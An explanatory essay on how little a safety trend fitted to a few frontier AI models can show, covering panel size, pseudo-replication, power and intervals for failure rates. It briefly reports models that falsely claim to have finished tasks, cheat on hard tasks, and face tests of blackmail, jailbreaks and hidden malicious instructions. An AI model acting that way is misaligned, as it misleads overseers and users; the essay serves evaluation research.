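# How much a safety trend fitted to a few frontier AI models can show

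## What a safety trend is and what data it rests on

Developers and outside researchers test AI models for unsafe behaviour by giving them a set of prompts and counting how often the response is unacceptable. Some prompts ask for help with a crime. Others set a task that the model can finish more easily by cheating, or pressure it to deceive. A safety trend is a relation, fitted across several models, between their scores on these tests and their capability, size or release date. The models used in the fit are called the panel.

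People use safety trends mainly to reason about models that do not exist yet. If models have become safer as they became more capable, that is some reason to expect the next generation to be safer too. A trend in the other direction would be a reason to slow down. Both inferences depend on how well the data determine the trend, and the datasets are small. Some prominent ones cover only four or six models, and they rarely cover more than a few dozen.

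### Claims in both directions

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned, across multiple measures". An aligned model here is one that does what its instructions and its developer's rules intend. Barak called his graphs fake because he drew them from intuition. He also thought alignment was improving too slowly for the higher stakes of more capable models, and he listed dishonesty and exploiting loopholes among the unsolved problems.

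One of the measures he mentioned was compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Five days earlier, Guo and Wolfe (2026) had published *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, in which they scored six OpenAI models on 596 prompts. The compliance rates were 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Newer models generally scored higher, but the panel mixes quick models with models that reason at length before they answer, and the newest reasoning model scored two points below its predecessor. Guo and Wolfe also expected some of the rise because OpenAI has changed the Model Spec since it trained the older models.

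Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, made a similar claim for the Claude models of his employer, Anthropic. He relied on an automated audit, in which one language model tries to draw the target model into misbehaviour and another judges the transcript. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was a lot more aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May), and Opus 4.5 (November) was more aligned still. The comparison covers four models released on three dates within about six months. Leike called the audit very imperfect but the best measure to date. Anthropic uses it to guide its safety work, so scores would probably rise somewhat even if they were only weakly related to behaviour in real use.

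Ryan Greenblatt interprets the record differently in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), written for the AI safety group Redwood Research. He describes models that oversell their work, play down problems, falsely claim to have finished and, on very hard tasks, often cheat without making this clear. His evidence comes mostly from his own use of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on work that is unusually hard to do and to check. This is a weaker basis for a trend than Leike's four models. Greenblatt saw more brazen cheating from the newer model, but around the same time he had started giving models more of the tasks on which they tend to cheat.

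His main objection to the optimistic trend does not depend on those observations. Misalignment shows up most on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. That limit rises with each generation, so a fixed set of prompts ends up further below it. The failure rate on those prompts can then drop while behaviour at the limit stays the same or gets worse.

Claims that safety fails to keep up with capability also come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's actual lives, reports results for 15 models under the heading "Safety Does Not Follow Capability". In one comparison of two models, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer.

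### From prompts to a line

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied this procedure to up to 22 models from nine developers. To measure capability, they gave the models 500 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, then put both results on a common scale and averaged them. To measure safety, they ran benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. One was AgentHarm, in which a language model graded responses to 44 harmful tasks. They then correlated the capability and safety scores. Another careful team could have chosen different models, tasks or measures of capability, and would have fitted a different line.

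Guo and Wolfe made further choices in turning responses into percentages. They used GPT-5 Thinking as their grader and gave it the Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt. The grader scored every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe took the median and counted 6 or 7 as compliant and anything lower as a failure. Six models answering 596 prompts produced 3,576 responses and 17,880 grader scores, which Guo and Wolfe reduced to six percentages, one for each model. The grader is also one of the six models and has the highest percentage.

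### Why panels stay small

Researchers can add prompts more easily than models, because only a few companies build frontier models. OpenAI built six of the 22 models in the panel that Wang and colleagues assembled. Models from one developer tend to share data and training methods, so these six probably amount to fewer than six independent cases.

Old models also become unavailable. OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 27 June 2026 and o3, one of the six models in Guo and Wolfe's panel, on 26 August. The announcement did not affect the programming interface through which researchers usually run tests. But Lin (2025) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that developers can also withdraw models there or update them without notice. After an update, the same name may refer to a model that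 behaves differently.

Agent tests cover even fewer models, because a single item can take many model calls, which costs money, and some models cannot use the tools. Of the 22 models in Wang and colleagues' study, 19 had scores on AgentHarm and only five on AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it works on. Eighteen had usable scores on all three benchmarks with broad coverage. Each model ran once per benchmark.

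### Many prompts, few models

Suppose that a team tests five models on the same 200 prompts, with one response to each. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Capability score | Failures in 200 prompts | Failure rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 18% | 2.7 |
| B | 50 | 18 | 9% | 2.0 |
| C | 60 | 28 | 14% | 2.5 |
| D | 70 | 12 | 6% | 1.7 |
| E | 80 | 16 | 8% | 1.9 |

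The team has 1,000 graded responses, 200 from each of five models. The number of responses per model determines how precisely the team can estimate that model's failure rate. The trend compares models with each other, so it rests on five data points, one per model. In the best-fitting straight line, the failure rate falls by 2.3 percentage points for every ten-point increase in capability.

The standard error in the last column is how far an estimate typically falls, by chance, from the value it estimates. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would typically have moved model A's rate by two or three points. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error.

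A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It runs from −1, for points on a perfect falling line, through 0, for no linear relation, to +1, for points on a perfect rising line. For the five models it is −0.74. Wang and colleagues used Spearman's version, which compares the rank order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their LMArena Elo, a capability rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. It concludes that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. That conclusion requires a set of models large enough to rule out a moderate correlation, because a small set can easily produce 0.10 when the true value is well away from zero.

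The slope of a fitted line is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the invented panel, the interval for the slope runs from a fall of 6.1 points per ten points of capability to a rise of 1.5, under the usual assumption of normally distributed scatter around a straight line. The data are therefore compatible with a steep improvement, no change or a slight deterioration.

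The p-value for this slope is 0.15. If capability had no relation to the failure rate, and every other assumption in the calculation held, about 15% of such studies would still find a slope at least this far from zero, relative to its standard error. The p-value is not the probability that there is no trend, and a value above the customary cut-off of 0.05 does not show that there is none. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) covers these and other common misreadings.

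Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true slope were exactly 2.3 points per ten, with the scatter seen here, a new panel of five models with the same capability scores would have only about a 27% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05.

If the team treats its 1,000 responses as 1,000 independent cases, the slope stays at 2.3 points, but the p-value falls from 0.15 to about 0.001. Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication. Greenland and colleagues point out that a small p-value can come from the failure of any assumption behind it. Here the assumption of independence fails, because responses from the same model tend to resemble each other.

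*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates the error with two rats, each measured ten times, from a population whose true average is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true average. Averaging the measurements for each rat and treating the rats as two cases gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. More measurements per rat would narrow the wrong interval further but add no information about other rats. More prompts per model would have a similar effect. With 2,000 prompts per model and unchanged failure rates, the mistaken p-value in the invented example would be practically zero, while the correct one would still be 0.15.

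Lin applies this rule to comparisons of language models, where the independent unit is the model and results from very few models describe only those models. That may be enough for some researchers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the choice of model as fixed, reasoning that researchers usually choose judge models on purpose and do not seek to generalise to a population of them. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, accepts this if the claim is limited to the models in the study.

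On that basis, the invented team can say that model E failed less often than model A, and 200 prompts are enough to support that claim. Barak's claim is broader. It is about what happens "as models become more capable", which includes models outside any panel, so the models are the sample. It is harder to say what population they are a sample of, since nobody draws frontier models at random.

### Where the errors come from

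Five sources of error affect the points in a plot of safety against capability, and a study can reduce most of them by measuring the same models more thoroughly.

- Model scatter is the distance of models' true safety levels from the line, which would remain with unlimited prompts and averages out only over more models.
- Prompt-sampling error comes from using one finite set of prompts, and it matters whenever a claim extends to what NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, describes as the wider population of similar questions.
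- Run-to-run noise arises because models choose their words partly at random, so that a model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time.
- Wording noise is the change in a score when someone rephrases the prompts without changing their meaning.
- Grader error occurs when the person, rule or language model doing the grading misjudges responses, and if more capable models write more convincing bad answers it can tilt the whole line.

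## What theory says about a line through three to six models

The invented team's interval for its slope ran from a fall of 6.1 points per ten points of capability to a rise of 1.5. A textbook formula calculates this interval from how far the models lie from the line, how widely they vary in capability, and how many there are. With three to six models, the interval is nearly always wide.

### The slope and its interval

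Let x be a model's capability score, y its failure rate and m the number of models. The usual best-fitting line makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Sxx, with Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̄ and ȳ are the panel's averages. Sxx measures how widely the models differ in capability. The typical distance of a model from the line is

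s = √(sum of squared distances / (m − 2)),

and the standard error of the slope is s / √Sxx. Chen, in *Simple Linear Regression*, states the same relation in terms of variances. The 95% confidence interval is b ± t × s / √Sxx, where the multiplier t depends on m − 2, the degrees of freedom.

Subtracting two matters a great deal in a small panel. A straight line has an adjustable height and slope, so it can pass exactly through any two points, and only the models beyond the second provide information about scatter. With three or four models, s is a very poor estimate, and t has to be large to allow for that.

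In the invented panel, with capability counted in tens, Sxx is 10 and the squared distances from the line add up to 43.1. So s is √(43.1 / 3) = 3.8, and the standard error of the slope is 3.8 / √10 = 1.2. With three degrees of freedom, t is 3.182, so the 95% confidence interval for the slope is −2.3 ± 3.8 points.

Lane's *Inferential Statistics for b and r* shows, with another five-point example, that testing the slope against zero is equivalent to testing the correlation against zero. The correlation needed for a p-value below 0.05 is therefore t / √(t² + m − 2). In the table below, t comes from Broward College's *t Distribution* (2020), and the thresholds for rank correlations come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*.

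| Models | Critical t | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 | Rank correlation needed, exact test | Smallest true correlation detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.706 | 0.997 | none is enough | not defined |
| 4 | 4.303 | 0.950 | none is enough | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3.182 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 2.776 | 0.811 | 0.886 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 2.120 | 0.468 | 0.472 | 0.62 |

Three models must lie almost perfectly on a line for the trend to pass the ordinary significance test. The invented panel's correlation of −0.74 is too weak to pass with five models, though it would pass easily with 18.

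The thresholds in the third column depend on the assumptions Lane lists: a straight-line relation, equal scatter along the whole line and normally distributed errors. Failure rates near zero fit the last two poorly, because they have little room to scatter downwards. The thresholds also assume that the models are independent. If several come from one developer, the correlation needed is probably higher than the table shows.

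### Counting the possible orders

A permutation test does not assume normal errors. It holds the capability scores fixed, shuffles the failure rates among the models in every possible way, and counts how many arrangements give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. If capability had nothing to do with failure, every arrangement would be equally likely.

Four models can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, one perfectly rising and one perfectly falling. A two-sided permutation test counts both, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, and four models cannot reach 0.05 even if safety improves at every step. This limit applies to ranks and to evenly spaced capability scores. With unevenly spaced scores, one perfect order can give a stronger correlation than the opposite order, and the p-value can then drop to 1/24. The ordinary test can give p < 0.05 with four models,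 but only by assuming normal scatter, and four points are far too few to check that assumption.

Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and only a perfect trend is significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test. In *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, Lane works through an example of five points with one neighbouring pair out of order. The rank correlation is 0.90, but five of the 120 orders give a correlation at least that high and another five give one at least as strongly negative, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.08.

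Guo and Wolfe scored six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Thinking. The rank correlation between release order and compliance is 0.83 when the two GPT-5 models are placed in whichever order favours the trend. With six models, the correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level, so this visibly rising series narrowly misses significance, with a p-value of 0.058.

### How many models a moderate trend would take

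Thresholds show what a panel must look like to pass the test. They leave open how often a real trend would produce such a panel. R. A. Fisher's transformation gives a good approximation. It turns a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which varies from study to study in a roughly normal way, with a standard deviation of 1 / √(m − 3). For 80% power, the true z must lie 2.80 of these standard deviations from zero: 1.96 to get to the threshold, and another 0.84 so that four studies in five pass it. Solving for the number of models gives m = (2.80 / z)² + 3.

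If the true correlation is 0.5, capability accounts for a quarter of the variance in failure rates. This correlation has z = 0.549, and detecting it takes about 29 models. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. With six models, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 16% of the time.

The last column of the table uses the same equation to give the smallest effect detectable with each number of models. For 18 models it is 0.62, which matches the minimum that Wang and colleagues report for their 18-model panel, so they treat their null results as unresolved. Small panels can also show strong correlations that disappear as models are added, as one among their first seven models did by the time the panel reached 18.

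### Six models and any number of prompts

When an interval is wide, teams naturally want more data, and prompts are easier to add than models. To see how much more prompts help, suppose a team tests six models spaced one capability unit apart, each with a failure rate near 20%, on 100 prompts per model. Suppose the model scatter is 8 points, meaning that true failure rates typically lie that far from the line.

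The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 points. The variances of independent errors add, so the measured rates scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about √(8² + 4²) = 8.9 points. For six models spaced one unit apart, the squared distances from their mean position sum to 17.5. The standard error of the slope is therefore 8.9 / √17.5 = 2.14 points per unit. Multiplying by 2.776, the t value for four degrees of freedom, gives a 95% confidence interval of ±5.9 points per unit.

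The weakest and strongest models are five units apart, so 5.9 points per unit is about 30 points across that range. With an average failure rate of 20%, the fitted line would have to fall from about 35% to about 5% for the interval to exclude zero.

| Prompts per model | Standard error of each rate (points) | 95% half-width of the slope (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
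| 400 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 5.3 |

Increasing the number of prompts per model from 100 to 10,000 raises the total number of responses from 600 to 60,000 but narrows the interval by only about a tenth. Even with unlimited prompts, the half-width would still be 5.3, because the 8 points of scatter are real differences between models. Testing twelve models over the same range, with 100 prompts each, would reduce the half-width to about 3.7 with only 1,200 responses. Adding prompts is worthwhile while the prompt-sampling error is as large as the scatter, but most of the benefit is gone once the error is half as large as the scatter.

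If every model answers the same prompts, the calculation slightly overstates how much the prompts contribute to the error, because an unusually hard set raises all six failure rates together and changes the slope little. Using the same prompts does not change the floor of 5.3.

Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that randomise whole clinics or villages instead of individual patients. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials with a fixed number of clusters* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of support workers for breastfeeding mothers, which would randomise 40 teams of midwives, 20 to each arm. The planners hoped to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If 7% of the variation came from differences between teams, at the upper end of estimates from similar trials, the trial could detect a rise of no less than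 12 percentage points with 80% power, however many women each team recruited.

The same arithmetic applies to the six models. With a scatter of 8 points, differences between models account for about 4% of the variation in individual responses. That is enough to make the 600 responses only about as informative as 125 responses that each came from a different model. The 60,000 responses are equivalent to about 156, and adding more prompts would not raise that number. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, a psychology paper, finds the same kind of limit when every participant responds to every item, which is how most safety tests work.

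The 8 points of scatter are an assumption, and probably too low for panels that mix developers. Two of the safety measures that Wang and colleagues used were for blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The standard deviations between models were 26 and 28.5 points, while the median standard errors within a model were 4.0 and 2.3. Capability was only weakly correlated with either measure on the larger of their panels, so most of the spread between models would remain as scatter around a line. With a scatter of 25 points, the half-width in the six-model example would be about 17 points per unit. Models from a single developer may well have more similar scores.

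All these half-widths also hold only if the team knows the scatter, but in practice it has to estimate the scatter from the same six data points. Across repeated panels, 95% of the half-widths would fall between about 2 and 10 points, so some teams would get a reassuringly narrow interval by luck.

### Significant slopes from small panels

A trend that reaches significance with only six models may be much weaker than it looks. Gelman and Carlin (2014) argue in *Beyond Power Calculations* that when power is low, only estimates much larger than the true effect can reach significance, so the significant ones overstate it. They call this a Type M (magnitude) error, and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error.

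Gelman and Carlin give the example of a 2013 study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8.1 points. Because polling was stable, they put the largest plausible difference at about 2 points. If the true difference were 2 points, a study with that standard error would have 6% power to detect it. Statistically significant estimates would overstate its size by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

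Suppose the true slope in the six-model example is a fall of 2 points per unit, a valuable improvement of 10 points across the panel. At the typical half-width, a significant estimate must be at least 5.9 points per unit, about three times the true slope. Smaller estimates can be significant when the models happen to lie close to the line. With those included, the power is about 11%, significant slopes are on average about 2.4 times as steep as the true slope, and about 3% of them have the wrong sign.

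*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, recommends other summaries, including the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would count as significant. For safety trends, this number is easy to report and interpret. A reader who learns that only slopes beyond about 6 points per unit could have been significant will not take a slope of 7 at face value. Neither approach corrects the estimate itself. The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, so it also affects a reader who hears only about the striking trends.

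### The weight of one model

Models at the ends of the capability range affect the slope more than models in the middle. In the six-model example, adding 10 points to the strongest model's failure rate shifts the slope by 1.4 points per unit, while the same change to a model next to the centre shifts it by 0.3.

The line fitted to the invented panel of five falls by 2.3 points per ten. Removing model A, the weakest, roughly halves the fall to 1.1, while removing model E, the strongest, increases it to 3.1.

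Doubling the spread in capability halves the slope's standard error. Adding an old, weak model to the panel can therefore make the slope more precise, but it also makes the slope depend heavily on that model. Suppose five recent models score between 70 and 74 on capability and a team adds one that scores 40. The old model's leverage, which measures how strongly a point pulls the line towards itself, is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, so the line passes almost exactly through it. The trend is then a comparison between one old model and the average of five new ones, and anything peculiar to the old model becomes part of the slope.

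In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated how the amount of safety training needed to reach a fixed target grows with model size in open models, then repeated the measurement on a second model family. He notes that the replication for one of the two risks he retested depends on the smallest model. Refitting the line with each model left out in turn takes a few seconds and would reveal this kind of dependence.

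### Beyond the panel

A prediction for the next model has to allow for more than the uncertainty of the slope. The next model will have scatter of its own, and the line becomes less certain the further it runs past the data. For a new model at capability x₀, the standard error of the prediction is

s × √(1 + 1/m + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx).

If the invented team's next model scores 90, ten points above model E, the line predicts a failure rate of 4.1%. The 95% prediction interval, cut off at zero, runs from 0% to about 22%, a range that includes every failure rate already in the panel.

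That interval still assumes the straight line continues. It cannot continue for long, because it reaches a failure rate of zero at a capability score of about 108. Other curves fit the five points equally well. The table compares a straight line, a parabola, and an exponential curve, in which the failure rate falls by a constant percentage at each step.

| Curve | Typical miss within the panel (points) | Predicted failure rate at capability 100 |
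|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.9 | 1.8% |
| Exponential decline | 2.9 | 4.5% |
| Parabola | 2.7 | 10.8% |

The parabola fits slightly better, as it must because it has an extra adjustable number, and it turns upwards near model E. These data provide no good reason to choose or reject it. But at a score of 100, its predicted failure rate is six times that of the straight line.

Suppose the total effort of correcting a model is a sum of several power laws, one for each kind of failure, that grow at different rates. Canale proves that any straight line fitted to small models on logarithmic axes then underestimates the effort for larger ones. The total curves upwards because slowly growing kinds of failure can dominate among small models, while the fastest-growing kind eventually dominates. In his toy model, a fit over the available sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, although the fastest-growing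 failure that developers correct has an exponent of 1.15. If some kinds of failure level off or disappear as models grow, the bias can go the other way.

He recommends reporting the slope between each neighbouring pair of models as well as the overall fit, and resampling whole models, not only prompts, when estimating the uncertainty. Local slopes that rise steadily suggest upward curvature, and slopes that shrink or change sign suggest levelling off or a U-shape. In the invented panel, the local slopes are −9, +5, −8 and +2. With so few models, nobody could tell whether that zigzag is a pattern or scatter. In Canale's survey of published trends with model size, most comparisons involve two to five sizes within one family.

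### Error in the capability score

The standard calculation assumes that capability is known exactly, but benchmarks measure it with error. Random error spreads the scores out along the horizontal axis without adding any real difference in safety, so the fitted slope is shallower on average. It is roughly the true slope multiplied by V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true capability in the panel and E is the variance of the error.

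In the six-model example, the variance of the models' true capability, V, is 3.5. If the capability score is typically wrong by one unit, the distance between neighbouring models, the fitted slope will be about 3.5 / 4.5 of the true slope. A true fall of 4 points per unit then looks like a fall of about 3. A weak trend between safety and capability can therefore result from a noisy capability score.

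Measurement error in capability scores weakens a slope more when the models' scores are close together. In Wang and colleagues' data, the median standard error on the knowledge test MMLU was 1.6 points and the standard deviation between models was 8.7, so the error would weaken a slope by only about 3%. Frontier models are more alike. If a panel's MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the same 1.6-point error would make up over a quarter of the variance. Testing on more questions would fix this, but it wouldn't fix the mismatch that Wang and colleagues point out, which is that their capability score measures static knowledge, not planning or tool use.

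### Whether frontier models are a sample at all

The analysis above treats the panel as a sample that could have contained different models. A critic can reply that the panel is not a sample, because a careful team can test nearly every frontier model that matters. If the panel is the whole population, the slope is a fact about those models and there are no others to generalise to.

The critic is right if the line is only meant to describe released models. In the six-model example, the scatter between models would then be part of what the line summarises, and only the error from prompts would count as uncertainty. The half-width would fall from 5.9 to about 1.9 points per unit with 100 prompts per model, and to about 0.2 with 10,000. Wang and colleagues treat their comparisons between benchmarks this way, calling them descriptions of a fixed roster and not tests about a population.

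Social scientists have debated the same question, since they often have data on every case. *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population rather than a sample?* (2009), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, addresses whether a p-value still means anything when someone has data on an entire population of legal cases. A later post, *How does inference for next year's data differ from inference for unobserved data* (2014), returns to part of the answer, which is that the relevant uncertainty for predictions about future cases comes from variation from year to year. The equivalent for frontier models is variation from one model to the next, which is the model scatter. The next model is outside any population that a team can test today, so the wider interval applies whenever somebody uses the trend to make predictions about it.

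Causal claims have a similar difficulty. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) finds that even with data on all 50 US states, uncertainty remains about what an intervention would do, because each state shows only one of its possible outcomes. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for applied economists, describes both this uncertainty and sampling uncertainty as missing data, either units outside the sample or the outcomes that observed units would have had under different conditions. Someone who says that greater capability makes models safer needs to know how GPT-5 would have behaved with the same safety training and less capability, which testing every released model does not show. The parallel is imperfect, because these methods work best when researchers know how units came to receive an intervention, and developers do not assign capability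 at random.

A trend across a few models should still persuade readers in some cases, such as when the effect is very large. The six-model design has about 80% power when the true slope is 8 points per unit, which means a drop from about 40% to almost zero across the panel. Gelman and Carlin calculate that, for normally distributed estimates, significant results from a study with 80% power overstate the effect by only about 12% on average.

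Knowing the mechanism behind a trend helps prediction even more, because the line is then not the only evidence. Suppose a developer changes its training to stop models from falsely reporting that they have finished a task. In a controlled comparison, the rate of false reports falls from 50% to 5%, and it stays low in the next three models trained the same way. Those three points alone would prove little, but the experiment shows why the rates are low and gives a reason to expect a low rate in a fourth model that receives this training. If capability rose over the same period, the plot would show safety improving with capability, but a developer that built a more capable model without the new training would have no reason to expect the improvement.

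## How precisely a set of prompts measures one model

Any claim that one model is safer than another depends on how precisely a team has measured each model's failure rate. This rate is hardest to measure precisely when failures are rare, as they now are for many frontier models on standard tests.

### The standard error of a failure rate

If a model fails on a share p of n independent prompts, with one response to each, the standard error of that share is

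√(p(1 − p) / n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts as a random sample from an imagined, unlimited collection of similar prompts. The measured rate then estimates the rate on the whole collection, and its standard error already includes run-to-run noise.

| Prompts | Standard error at a 50% failure rate (points) | At 20% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
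| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A measured rate of 20% on 100 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 28%. When failures are rare, the standard error is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, a test with 100 prompts has a standard error about as large as the rate.

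### Comparing two models

When two models answer separate sets of prompts, the variances of their rates add, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The number of prompts that each model needs for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

For failure rates of 15% and 20%, this is 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 prompts per model. With 200 prompts per model, a team could expect to detect an improvement on 20% only if the rate fell to about 10% or lower.

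Detecting that a rare failure has become half as common is much harder. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that difference only 23% of the time.

Most safety tests give every model the same prompts, which allows a paired comparison. Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error of those differences. This gives the same result as

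√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, r is positive and the standard error shrinks.

In the invented panel, model B failed on 18 of 200 prompts and model C on 28, a difference of 5 points. If each model had been given different prompts, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the 95% interval would run from −1.2 to 11.2, so the difference could be due to chance. Suppose instead that both models were given the same prompts, and that both failed on 14, C alone on another 14, and B alone on 4. The correlation between their results is then 0.58, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1.

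With a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a rate of 15% from one of 20% takes about 450 shared prompts instead of 900 for each model. But the calculation requires the result for every prompt, so a reader who has only two published percentages cannot do it.

### Variants of one scenario

The formulas so far assume independent prompts. Test builders often write a scenario once and then vary the names, the setting or the phrasing, and a model that fails on one variant will probably fail on others. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

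SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

Here s is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the overall failure rate, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts from the same scenario. If variants tend to fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 prompts, which are made from 20 scenarios with five variants each. The ordinary standard error is 4.0 points. If the model fails on all five variants in two scenarios, three variants in another two, one variant in four more, and none in the remaining 12, the clustered standard error is larger. The average is one failure per scenario, and the squared differences from that average add up to 2 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 0 + 12 × 1 = 52. The clustered standard error is therefore √52 / 100, or 7.2 points, which is about what 31 independent prompts would give. If the model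 failed on either all or none of the variants in each scenario, the 100 prompts would be only as precise as 20 independent ones.

Miller measured the size of this correction on three benchmarks using Anthropic models. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test; 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in many languages; and 3.05 times on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. A ratio of three means that the test is about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

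Safety tests have the same structure. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic reports its tests of those models, introduces a set of conversations about covert influence campaigns, with 10 conversations generated from each of 16 scenarios. Those 160 conversations give as much information as somewhere between 16 and 160 independent ones, depending on how similar the outcomes within a scenario are. If the correlation within scenarios were 0.3, they would give as much information as about 43 independent conversations.

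Attacks by people need even more care. If an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the model's last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different attacker or a new random seed.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent cases are nearly normally distributed. Tests with tens of prompts may be too small for this approximation to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail to contain the true rate.

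The researchers drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the right one. At 100 questions, normal intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test's own results, were also too narrow.

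That 92.5% is an average over all possible rates. Safety tests mostly deal with low rates, where the normal interval contains the true rate much less often. With 100 prompts, it does so only about 87% of the time when the true failure rate is 2%, and only about 63% of the time when it is 1%. The main reason is that many such tests record no failures, which makes the estimated standard error zero and leaves the interval with no width. The bootstrap has the same problem, because every resample of 100 passes also contains only passes.

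For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate instead of the measured one. Their Bayesian interval treats all rates as equally likely before the test. After k failures in n prompts, the rate has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

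They also tried the Clopper–Pearson interval, usually called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. It is right at least 95% of the time whatever the true rate, but they consider it wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) calls that extra width a modest cost and finds all the standard alternatives to the normal interval reasonable. The differences between them are small beside the error in the normal formula:

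| Method | 2 failures in 40 prompts | 0 failures in 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.8% to 11.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6% to 16.9% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian | 1.5% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues ran similar simulations for clustered questions and for comparisons of two models. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size; intervals from Miller's clustered standard errors were still too narrow in small tests. In paired comparisons, the Bayesian method again did best.

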